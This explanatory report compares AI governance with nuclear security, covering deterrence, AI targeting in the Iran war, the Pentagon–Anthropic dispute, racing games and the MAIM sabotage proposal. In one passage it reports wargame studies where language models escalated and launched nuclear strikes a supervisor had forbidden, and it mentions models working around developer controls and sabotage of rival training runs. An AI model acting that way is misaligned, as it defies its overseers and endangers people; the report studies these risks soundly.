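# AI arms races and the nuclear security comparison: what guarding nuclear material teaches about protecting AI

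## What is compared when AI is likened to nuclear weapons

The nuclear analogy compares artificial intelligence (AI) with nuclear technology. Politicians, heads of AI companies and scholars use it to convey how dangerous AI may become and to argue for particular ways of controlling it. They mostly point out that both technologies grew out of scientific breakthroughs and have peaceful and military uses, that states compete for both, and that a disaster with either could harm whole societies. But "nuclear technology" can mean bombs, power stations, a treaty, inspectors or armed guards, and people who draw the comparison often do not say which of these they mean.

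One part of the comparison concerns theft. Governments have spent eight decades trying to keep the ingredients of nuclear bombs away from rival states, thieves and terrorists. The companies that build the most capable AI systems now hold files that foreign intelligence services have good reason to want, and the people protecting those files can look at what nuclear guards have learned.

### The ingredients

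A nuclear explosion needs fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. When a neutron splits an atom of this material, the atom releases more neutrons, which split more atoms. If enough of the material is packed together, this chain reaction grows uncontrollably. Both materials are hard to produce. Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, which cannot sustain the reaction, and only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which can. Enrichment raises that share, nowadays with long series of fast-spinning centrifuges. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent. Regulators call it highly enriched from 20 per cent upwards, and bomb designers prefer about 90. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a chemical plant must then separate it from the spent fuel.

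A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights. During training, a computer processes an enormous amount of text, images or other data and gradually adjusts the weights until the model's output is good. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training or asking the developer. Processing power, which the field calls compute, comes mostly from specialised chips in large data centres. Several proposals for controlling AI treat those chips as the counterpart of uranium, though chips don't emit radiation that a detector could find.

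A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. The term sometimes also implies danger. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) uses "frontier AI" for highly capable models whose abilities could pose a severe risk to public safety.

### Four nuclear subjects

Deterrence concerns states that already have nuclear weapons. Its best-known doctrine, mutual assured destruction, dates from the late 1950s. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) explains that under this doctrine, if two hostile states both have weapons that can survive the other's first strike, each will hold back from a large attack for fear of nearly certain, devastating retaliation.

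International safeguards are meant to detect whether a government that has promised not to build a bomb is cheating with its own nuclear material. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, are unarmed and make no arrests. They compare a state's records with their own measurements to check whether any plutonium or uranium is missing from its civilian programme.

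In nuclear security, the government is the defender, and its adversaries are thieves, terrorists and disloyal employees. It uses fences, armed guards, background checks and a force that can recover whatever is stolen.

Reactor safety deals with accidents, which can happen without an adversary. A flawed reactor design and operators' mistakes caused the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Engineers and regulators try to prevent such accidents with safety margins, licences and the reporting of near misses.

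An inspector's seal on a government's drum of plutonium shows afterwards that someone has opened it, but does not stop thieves from taking it. A guard may stop thieves, but not the government that employs the guard. Neither helps if the drum leaks. AI protections are similarly limited. Encryption and staff vetting at an AI company make its model weights harder to steal, but they do not show a foreign government what the company is training or make the model behave well once the public is using it. AI also poses a hazard that fits none of the four subjects, because a model, unlike plutonium, may itself work around the controls its developers put on it.

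People who agree that AI needs "safeguards" may mean different things, because the word has several uses. In older American use it also covers protection against theft, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission still labels sensitive papers about a site's defences "Safeguards Information". An American study of safeguards from the 1970s may therefore be about hijacked lorries, while an IAEA document on safeguards is about governments diverting nuclear material. AI companies now also use the word for the filters and trained refusals that keep a model from helping with, say, a biological weapon.

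### Who makes the comparison

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate in May 2023 that the IAEA was a precedent for regulating a technology like AI, as the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich recounts in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. That same month, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) opens with an interview in which Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also pointed to the IAEA when asked about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the first atomic bomb.

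Elon Musk said at the South by Southwest festival in March 2018 that AI was far more dangerous than nuclear weapons. A September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay lists his remark among several others. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, recommends a history of the atomic bomb to employees. He has also drawn a parallel with Leo Szilard, the physicist who foresaw the bomb and tried to warn people. He describes the most powerful models as a kind of nuclear material that somebody could turn into a weapon.

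American officials have tended to compare AI development to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Gibbons, writing in War on the Rocks in September 2026, gives two examples. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the project to race to advanced AI, and in February 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". On 30 June 2026 the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, called the capabilities of frontier models "akin to digital nuclear weapons" in a speech the agency published as *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026).

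Ratcliffe made his remark after the US government had placed an export control on Anthropic's two strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June, forcing the company to cut off access to them. An AFP report in The Straits Times, *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*, interpreted the remark as a tacit defence of that hard line. But a few sentences after the comparison, Ratcliffe told the audience that the CIA could not wait for a risk-free approach and had to move fast and be aggressive.

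So people who agree that AI is like the bomb can want opposite things. Altman and Hassabis used the comparison to argue for an international agency, and the commission used it to argue for a race. The historian Niall Ferguson sees a race and wants to calm it. In *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, Ferguson (2026) argues that the United States and China need the strategic doctrine and arms control that steadied the Cold War, which they lack. An OpenAI paper on international security also puts the closest historical parallel in the first years of the Cold War, but concedes that the world came through them with harrowing close calls and "a great degree of luck".

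### Hatz's review of the research

Scholars have been more specific than politicians about what they borrow from the nuclear domain. Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history or institutions to draw lessons for governing AI. Hatz searched two large academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then read titles, abstracts and introductions and followed up reference lists. Hatz included works whose main purpose was to offer insight into AI risks or governance and which drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, defined broadly enough to include Cold War rivalry. Hatz excluded works that discussed the comparison without engaging properly with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed that existing treaties or law cover particular uses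 of AI, such as AI-enabled weapons.

Those rules favour authors who found something useful in nuclear history. They exclude any writer who examined the comparison closely, judged it worthless and recommended nothing. Many of the 43 selected works are sceptical about borrowing particular ideas from nuclear history, but the sample cannot show how often the comparison is worthless.

Hatz sorts the works by the problem they address. One group covers the early years, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failed attempts at international control after the war. Grace (2015) studied Szilard's efforts to persuade fellow physicists to keep fission research secret and found that their success was limited or ambiguous. Ord (2022) examined Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they reach powerful AI, since their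 key ideas would leak and rivals would be close behind. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the years from 1944 to 1951, when serious people proposed, without success, handing the whole technology to an international body. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) attribute the Soviet rejection of the American plan to a suspicion that it would lock in American dominance, and they expect rivals to view any similar AI proposal the same way.

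A second group deals with strategy between states. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each side would be deterred from seeking dominance alone because its AI infrastructure is vulnerable to attack. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), named after Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, proposes that member states regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and restrict supplies to outsiders. Stafford and colleagues (2022) built a formal model that combines a nuclear arms race with a patent race. In their model, spending on safety can raise the total risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner, and closely matched competitors are especially dangerous.

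The remaining works concern institutions. Some look at international ones, above all the IAEA, though most of these stress that inspectors would find fast-changing software far harder to monitor than nuclear material. Others look at domestic regulation of nuclear power, aviation, medicines and finance. They propose that AI developers should have to show that their risks stay below a set threshold, that governments should investigate accidents and near misses, and that liability law should settle in advance who pays for a catastrophe. Hatz finds this strand the most recent and quite optimistic.

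The list includes a body of work on each of deterrence, international safeguards and reactor safety, but none on the fourth nuclear subject, nuclear security, which is the protection of material against thieves and terrorists. Theft comes up mostly in passing, as in Ord's account of Soviet spies or the brief mention of securing model weights in Hendrycks's strategy.

Hatz's main finding is that writers can use the comparison with nuclear weapons without copying any nuclear policy. Critics object that the two technologies are too different. Klyman and Piliero (2024), whom Hatz answers, argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. Participants in a meeting written up by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) added that states developed and tightly controlled nuclear weapons, while private companies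 drive AI. Hatz accepts these differences but sees three uses for the comparison. Terms such as deterrence and stability help people say exactly where competition in AI departs from the Cold War. The comparison can also provide warnings, because it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. Finally, it encourages bolder proposals. If Niels Bohr could press Churchill and Roosevelt to accept international control of atomic energy, then an international monopoly on computing power is at least a respectable thing to discuss. Hatz grants that these uses require some similarity between the two fields, but far less than copying a policy would.

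In 1942, physicists on what became the Manhattan Project asked whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, did the calculations, and found that it could not. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* presents this as the way to handle claims of AI catastrophe. The lesson is to investigate a frightening hypothesis until there is enough evidence to make a decision, which is general advice that would apply equally well to vaccines.

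### Whether a loose comparison misleads

Audiences may read more into the nuclear comparison than a careful author intended. Horowitz and Kahn think it inflates expectations and draws attention away from practical rules for particular sectors. *Today's AI Threat*, a commentary from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous moments of the nuclear arms race. *The Digital Gorilla*, a 2026 paper on AI and the distribution of power, calls the general problem the "analogy trap", in which policymakers govern AI through borrowed categories that do not fit and end up with contradictory policies.

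The comparison misleads most when it borrows nuclear terms, because people associate those terms with nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, and a missile attack is hard to miss. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", they threaten sabotage in response to a rival's research effort, which they may see unclearly or misjudge. Hendrycks and colleagues can explain that difference, but a minister who remembers only the name may assume that the two arrangements are equally stable.

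Even the nuclear record may be less of a success than the comparison implies. The *Foreign Affairs* essay argues that many states gave up the bomb for reasons that had little to do with inspectors. South Korea and Taiwan did so under heavy American pressure, and Sweden and Switzerland because of the cost. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined to get the bomb and did. Anybody who proposes an "IAEA for AI" because only nine states have nuclear weapons is crediting the agency with results that had other causes.

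Hatz's last reply is that scholars should keep examining the comparison because policymakers already use it. That justifies studying the comparison but does little to justify spreading it. The critics have done more to show how the comparison could distort policy than to show that it has. In the clearest recent case, Ratcliffe's, the nuclear language came eighteen days after the export control.

Critics of the comparison can also be careless about its nuclear side. A common objection is that nuclear technology has a hard line between peaceful and dangerous uses and AI has none. Röhrlich, who has written a history of the IAEA, answers that most proliferation crises were disputes over where that line lay, and that governments negotiated it and settled for the instruments they could agree on.

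## Military uses of AI and the arms-race comparison

Nuclear diplomats had to negotiate a line between peaceful and military use. That line is harder to draw in AI because armed forces use much the same models as everyone else. Anthropic sells its Claude models to programmers and offices. Amodei (2026) writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company also put them on the US government's classified networks, where agencies used them for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations.

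### Targeting in the Iran war

Commanders also use AI to help choose what to bomb. The data company Palantir built the Maven Smart System under a $1.3 billion Pentagon contract. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), the software combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals in a single display. It classifies possible targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike plans almost instantly. During the Iran war it included Claude, which ranked targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike.

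The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. With Maven's help they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total after a month at 13,000. These figures show how fast Maven can supply targets, but they are a poor guide to how the war was going. By July Admiral Brad Cooper, who runs the US command for the Middle East, was reportedly telling the White House that the list of targets had mostly run out. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers.

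The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, was among the places hit on the first day. In March, Military Times reported a toll of at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. In November, O'Connor put it at 156, including 120 children. The Pentagon had not published its findings by then, so most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg.

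The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) sets out the errors those officials described. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Walls, separate entrances and a playground had since appeared. An intelligence analyst noticed some of these changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military.

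Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* also draws on Bloomberg. It adds that the order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to finalize targets, that the Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff, and that some officers expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

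People disagree about how much AI is to blame for this. Former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans were at fault, and Cooper has said that humans kept the final decision on what to attack. No published report shows that Maven picked the school by itself. But when a system produces hundreds of targets a day, people can't check each one as carefully. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that operators have very little time to make sure each target is legitimate. Larry Lewis, who used to advise the US government on civilian harm, said that such deaths often come from false assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up such errors if it only copies existing procedures. On the evidence so far, the database was wrong long before Maven used it, and the pace of the assault removed a chance to notice the error.

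### AI in nuclear forces

A similar mistake in a nuclear force could kill millions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a February 2026 meeting where more than 60 specialists sorted the possible uses of AI in nuclear forces into eight kinds.

| Use | What AI would do |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Automate parts of weapons research, such as simulating explosions and the ageing of warheads |
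| Situation monitoring | Combine data from many sensors, including early warning of missile launches |
| Decision-making | Advise the president or other commanders |
| Planning | Draft and check operational plans and targeting procedures |
| Communications | Route messages and orders, and keep links working |
| Diagnostics and maintenance | Monitor equipment and predict faults |
| Force management | Help with training, logistics and deployments |
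| Force direction | Anything from more resilient communications to, at the extreme, launching weapons automatically |

The participants considered research among the less risky uses of AI, and thought that AI advice on decisions could be extremely dangerous. Much of their concern was about time. One panellist pointed out that a slow response to a possible attack can calm a crisis, because it gives diplomats and commanders time to talk and hold back. AI could also make hidden weapons easier to find, and a state that fears losing its missiles to a first strike has a reason to fire them early, even if AI plays no part in the launch decision.

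Experiments with language models give another reason for caution. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, who had five models play national leaders in a simulated world where they could negotiate trade deals, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five escalated early on, sometimes suddenly. Most of the models took some violent or nuclear actions, but these were rare, and peaceful actions were more common. In 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes that a supervisor had ordered them not to launch. The scenarios were invented and developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the results don't predict what a current model would do. They are still a good reason to test a model before it advises a general.

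### The Pentagon's strategy and its dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon had committed itself to speed before the war began. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads what the Trump administration calls the Department of War, issued an AI strategy memorandum headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" (Department of War, 2026). According to the law firm summary Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), it directs the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force, opens up its data and expands its computing power. It also sets up seven "Pace-Setting Projects", which AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, lists as Swarm Forge, Agent Network, Ender's Foundry, Open Arsenal, Project Grant, GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents. Each is to have a single accountable leader and an aggressive timetable, on the theory that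 failing quickly is a way to learn. Software companies often work this way, but people who look after nuclear weapons cannot.

Within weeks the department was in an open dispute with Anthropic. In a statement on 26 February, Amodei said that the company's contracts had never covered mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. He accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, but objected to them partly because he thought today's models were too unreliable.

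The Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use" of Claude. Amodei said it threatened to drop Anthropic, to designate it a "supply chain risk", a label no American company had received before, and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. He replied that the last two threats were contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. DW, the German broadcaster, quoted a Pentagon spokesman who denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If the denial is accurate, the two sides disagreed less about these uses than about whether a supplier may set conditions.

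Hegseth made the designation on 3 March under two laws, and the courts have split. In August a federal judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority required only a reasonable finding of risk, not bad intent. The government pointed to a case in which Claude would not help researchers at one agency, and to Anthropic's objection to a possible operation. It argued that a refusal mid-operation could lead to deaths.

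The ruling may not last. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case. The dispute has no close nuclear counterpart, because a warhead can't decline a task and the contractors who build warheads have no say in their use.

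The American and Chinese governments have both endorsed human control in general terms. The day after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) is vaguer, saying that Xi wanted the two countries to make sure that AI "remains under human control". No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how it would work. Even if both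 sides keep to it, the standard is low, because by Cooper's account humans had the final say over the targets in Iran, including Minab.

### What makes an arms race

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries. Cooper gave the same reason for using AI in Iran. When two rivals each see the other's speed as a reason to go faster, they are in something like an arms race, in which each side builds up weapons in response to the other.

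The usual explanation for arms races is the security dilemma. One state arms itself to feel safer. Its neighbour can't be sure the weapons are for defence, so it arms too, and the first state ends up with more to fear than before. This can happen even if neither wants a war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) start from a similar account, in which states compete because they have no authority above them and must look after themselves. The dilemma is worst when outsiders can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, which is often the case with AI. For example, a model that finds software flaws can help its owner repair or exploit them.

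Military AI therefore fits the term "arms race" quite well. Fujimoto and Benz build on a 2024 paper by Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who argue that AI weapons could set off arms races and make the world less stable. AI as a whole fits the term badly, because most AI is not a weapon and its benefits don't have to come at a rival's expense. For example, a Chinese hospital that uses AI to read scans faster does not put Americans in more danger.

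*The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay reproduced by QOSHE, argues that there is no single race to win. The United States and China compete separately over the best models, over chips and data centres, over whose technology other countries adopt, and over robots and factories. In January 2026 American firms controlled roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about 10 per cent, but Chinese firms were well placed to sell cheaper models abroad and to build AI into machines. The essay predicts that each country will lead in some areas. In a paper for the February meeting, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment raised the similar possibility that AI might spread gradually, as electricity and aviation did, without any "Hiroshima moment".

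People who call the whole field an arms race can reply that its military and civilian parts are not really separate, as the use of Claude in Maven shows. Hendrycks and colleagues go further: they think superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly everything, would speed up all weapons research at once, so a civilian lead would become a military one. The disagreement is mostly about how large and lasting the advantage of being first would be. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" only makes sense if that advantage is decisive.

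### Racing and restraint in numbers

In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth discusses several games that Cold War strategists used to think about nuclear rivalry. A simple example illustrates how the games differ. Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back. If only one races, it gets 4 points and the other gets 1. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, they spend heavily, cut corners and finish level with 2 each. In each pair of numbers below, A's points come first.

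| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 1). The same is true of B, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they held back. In this situation, known as the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to hold back gives little assurance, because each side gains by breaking it whatever the other does.

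Repetition can change that. Suppose the two players choose again every year, each can see what the other did, and either will race forever once the other has raced. A player who races first then gains 1 point that year and loses 1 point in every later year. If a player values each year at a fraction *d* of the year before, the later losses add up to *d*/(1 − *d*), which is at least 1 when *d* is a half or more. Players who care enough about the future will therefore hold back. Kluth thinks this is how the Cold War became stable. But it works only if each side can see the other racing and expects the game to continue. A government that expects the winner of the AI race to take everything does not expect the game to continue.

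Suppose that racing together might cause a catastrophe, such as both sides losing control of systems they built in a hurry, and that each side values this outcome at −18 points. If the probability of catastrophe is *q*, mutual racing is worth 2(1 − *q*) − 18*q* = 2 − 20*q* to each side. When *q* is 10 per cent, it is worth 0, the worst result in the table for both.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
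| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Racing is still the better choice against a rival who holds back, but holding back is now better against a rival who is certain to race (a payoff of 1 rather than 0). This is the game of chicken, named after drivers who speed towards each other to see who swerves. It has two stable outcomes, in which one side races and the other gives way. Restraint can therefore make sense without a treaty or any trust, but only for a side that believes the other won't stop. This gives each side a reason to look as if it will never slow down, and if both commit to racing, both get their worst outcome. If neither can convince the other, the equilibrium is for each to race half the time, so both race one time in four.

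With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a game of chicken when the chance of catastrophe passes 5 per cent, because 2 − 20*q* then drops below 1. This helps explain why arguments about slowing down so often become arguments about how likely a disaster is. It also gives the less worried side an advantage. If A puts the chance at 2 per cent and B puts it at 10, A will race whatever B does, and B, knowing this, will give way.

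Some governments may not rank the outcomes this way. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials would accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. For comparison, they report that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than about a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

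Both tables assume that a side racing alone runs no risk. If one careless developer could cause the catastrophe alone, and everyone would suffer from it, the payoffs change. At a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, racing alone is worth 4 × 0.9 − 18 × 0.1, or 1.8, which is less than the 3 points from holding back together. The only remaining reason to race is the fear that the other side is already racing, because holding back would then be worth −0.9 and joining in would be worth 0. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and Kluth would like the United States and China to start playing it. Good inspections might be enough in this game, because each side would hold back without being threatened once it was confident that the other was doing so.

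### The Manhattan Project as a model

American officials who call for a new Manhattan Project have in mind a race that one side wins. The original used 0.4 per cent of US economic output, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, and began out of fear that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. Szilard wrote the 1939 letter that warned President Roosevelt, and Albert Einstein signed it, which he later called the biggest regret of his life, according to War on the Rocks. The project is the standard example of winning a technological race, but the United States had misjudged its rival. Germany turned out to be nowhere near a bomb, and the project carried on after the German surrender.

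The framing has a practical appeal because a government could guard one secret site more easily than the offices of several companies. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the site's location wouldn't stay secret, since satellites would easily spot it. They imagine a compound in the American desert, filled with chips the government had requisitioned and with top researchers, many of whom would have to be Chinese nationals. China would have to accept permanent American dominance or attack the site, and they don't expect it to accept that dominance.

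Several participants in the February meeting objected that the US government can't rely on central secrecy when private companies build the technology. The meeting's report puts the Manhattan Project at under $50 billion and current investment in AI data centres at more than $400 billion. Companies are already spending on a scale that, if the comparison held, only a government could manage. The wartime project also failed to keep out Soviet spies, despite its secrecy.

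### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

As an alternative, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, propose deterrence by sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

One argument begins with a state that is close to building superintelligence. The state may be able to dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and everyone is in danger if it loses control. Its rivals are threatened either way, so they have a strong reason to stop the project before it finishes.

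They also have the means, which the paper describes as a ladder of increasingly serious actions. The first is spying on the developer's messages, staff and buildings. The second is covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data or degrading a training run, which the developer may never notice because training is unpredictable even when nothing is wrong. The third is open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, followed by missile strikes and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

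The paper argues that defending an AI project is impractical. Nobody can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in. So any state that thinks this through will expect to lose its project and won't attempt it.

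The authors believe the great powers are already in this situation, but that it needs maintenance. They argue that each side should know which actions the other would consider, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. Both sides should agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the superpowers limited their missile defences in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Both should also build the sites far from cities, develop better cyberweapons so that nobody needs to use missiles, and let inspectors distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. The authors hope inspection will eventually replace the threat of sabotage.

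Iran's attacks on data centres in the Gulf in 2026 show that even a state far weaker than the United States or China can hit such sites. They are less useful as evidence about deterrence, because Iran was already at war and was not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

Deterrence also requires a rival to notice the project in time. American aircraft detected the Soviet atomic test of 1949 from radioactive traces in the air. Even so, Panda points out, analysts argued about what they had found, and President Truman seems to have remained in doubt for years. A breakthrough in software leaves no such traces. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on AI companies is easy, because at most of them one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough. But a spy who reads a company's messages can still misjudge how close it is to a breakthrough. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves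 say that a project is at risk as soon as any rival *believes* it is too dangerous, so a false alarm could lead to an attack as easily as a real one.

It is also unclear what would count as crossing the line. The IAEA can state how much plutonium or enriched uranium is significant for a bomb. Panda doubts that anybody can do the same for computing power, since data, training methods and design matter too. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about AI systems that carry out AI research with no human involvement. Kluth writes that AI agents are already building the next generation of models at AI companies. If that is the line, nobody has publicly enforced it with sabotage, though covert sabotage would not be visible. The visible American response has been tighter chip restrictions and a summit.

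A government might not carry out the threat, because a missile attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a nuclear war. As a sign of how far states may go, Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But it didn't do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964. They argue that cyberattacks make missiles largely unnecessary. Cyberattacks do much less lasting damage, though. The researchers, their methods and any copies of the weights survive, so the developer can start again. Retaliation under MAIM therefore mainly buys time, whereas under mutual assured destruction it destroys a country. Hendrycks and colleagues would settle for a delay, since they want to postpone superintelligence until the great powers can agree on inspections.

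The argument is more convincing about how vulnerable data centres are than about how stable the standoff would be. If *The Myth of the AI Race* is right that no country can win outright, the standoff may also be unnecessary, because there would be no monopoly to prevent.

### The rival as thief

MAIM's escalation ladder counts stealing a rival's model weights as covert sabotage, alongside spoiling its training runs. The paper that proposes MAIM also recommends that developers protect those weights from terrorists. In principle, a company could allow for both with defences that stop criminals but not a superpower's intelligence service, though it is hard to imagine a government advising its own companies to do that.

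The state that is behind has the most to gain from theft, because stolen weights would spare it the cost of research and training. So the competitor a developer is hurrying to beat is also the most likely thief. Protecting against that thief takes time, because staff have to wait for background checks, work on isolated computers and share less with colleagues. Hendrycks and colleagues list balancing security and productivity among the problems with no neat solution.

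A developer that slows down to improve its security can sometimes expect to keep more of its lead. Suppose a company is six months ahead of a foreign rival, with a 50 per cent chance that the rival will steal its model and wipe out the lead. Its expected lead is three months. If it spends two months on security and cuts the chance of theft to 10 per cent, it can expect to keep 90 per cent of a four-month lead, or 3.6 months. If the same effort cuts the chance only to 40 per cent, its expected lead is 2.4 months, and it would have done better not to delay. The company has to guess how much the work will reduce the risk, and it bears all the losses from the delay, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. Governments do not let the operator of a site that holds plutonium decide whether security is worth the delay.

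## The scarce ingredient: fissile material and AI chips

Governments can impose strict rules on plutonium sites partly because everyone agrees on what those sites must not lose. Anyone who wants a bomb needs some kilograms of fissile metal, and no amount of knowledge can replace it. In a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, Panda recalls that Manhattan Project scientists understood this before the first test in July 1945. They knew of no "secret" that would keep other countries from building the bomb, because the physics was becoming common knowledge and a state with enough resources could work out the engineering.

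### Why nuclear control rests on material

Bomb makers use only two isotopes (variants of an element), uranium-235 and plutonium-239. A third, uranium-233, would also work, but no country has based its arsenal on it. Uranium ore is fairly common, but the costly industry that turns it into fissile material is scarce.

Physics largely sets the amount of material a bomb needs. Neutrons cause fission throughout a lump of metal but escape through its surface. Volume increases faster than surface area as the lump gets bigger, so above a certain size enough neutrons stay inside for the reaction to grow. The amount of metal at that size is called the critical mass, and for a bare sphere of weapons-grade uranium it is roughly 50 kilograms. Designers can use less if they surround the metal with a material that reflects neutrons, or compress it with explosives. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity"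 as 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. Critics have long called these figures too high, since the Nagasaki bomb held only about 6 kilograms of plutonium. But the two sides differ only by a factor of a few, and the amount a bomb needs hardly changes from one decade to the next.

Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are both radioactive, so border guards can screen lorries and containers for them. Screening works better for plutonium, because highly enriched uranium emits so little radiation that a smuggler can hide it behind lead.

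The line between peaceful and military use is the weakest of these properties. About one atom in 140 is uranium-235 in natural uranium, compared with about one in 22 in reactor fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent. Making that fuel takes well over half the work of reaching bomb grade, because the plant has already removed 118 of the 139 other atoms for each atom of uranium-235. A country that makes its own fuel is therefore much closer to a bomb than one that buys it. For this reason, the United States has sought nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries. Klyman and Piliero describe these countries as receiving fuel for their reactors and agreeing not to enrich uranium.

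### The case for controlling chips

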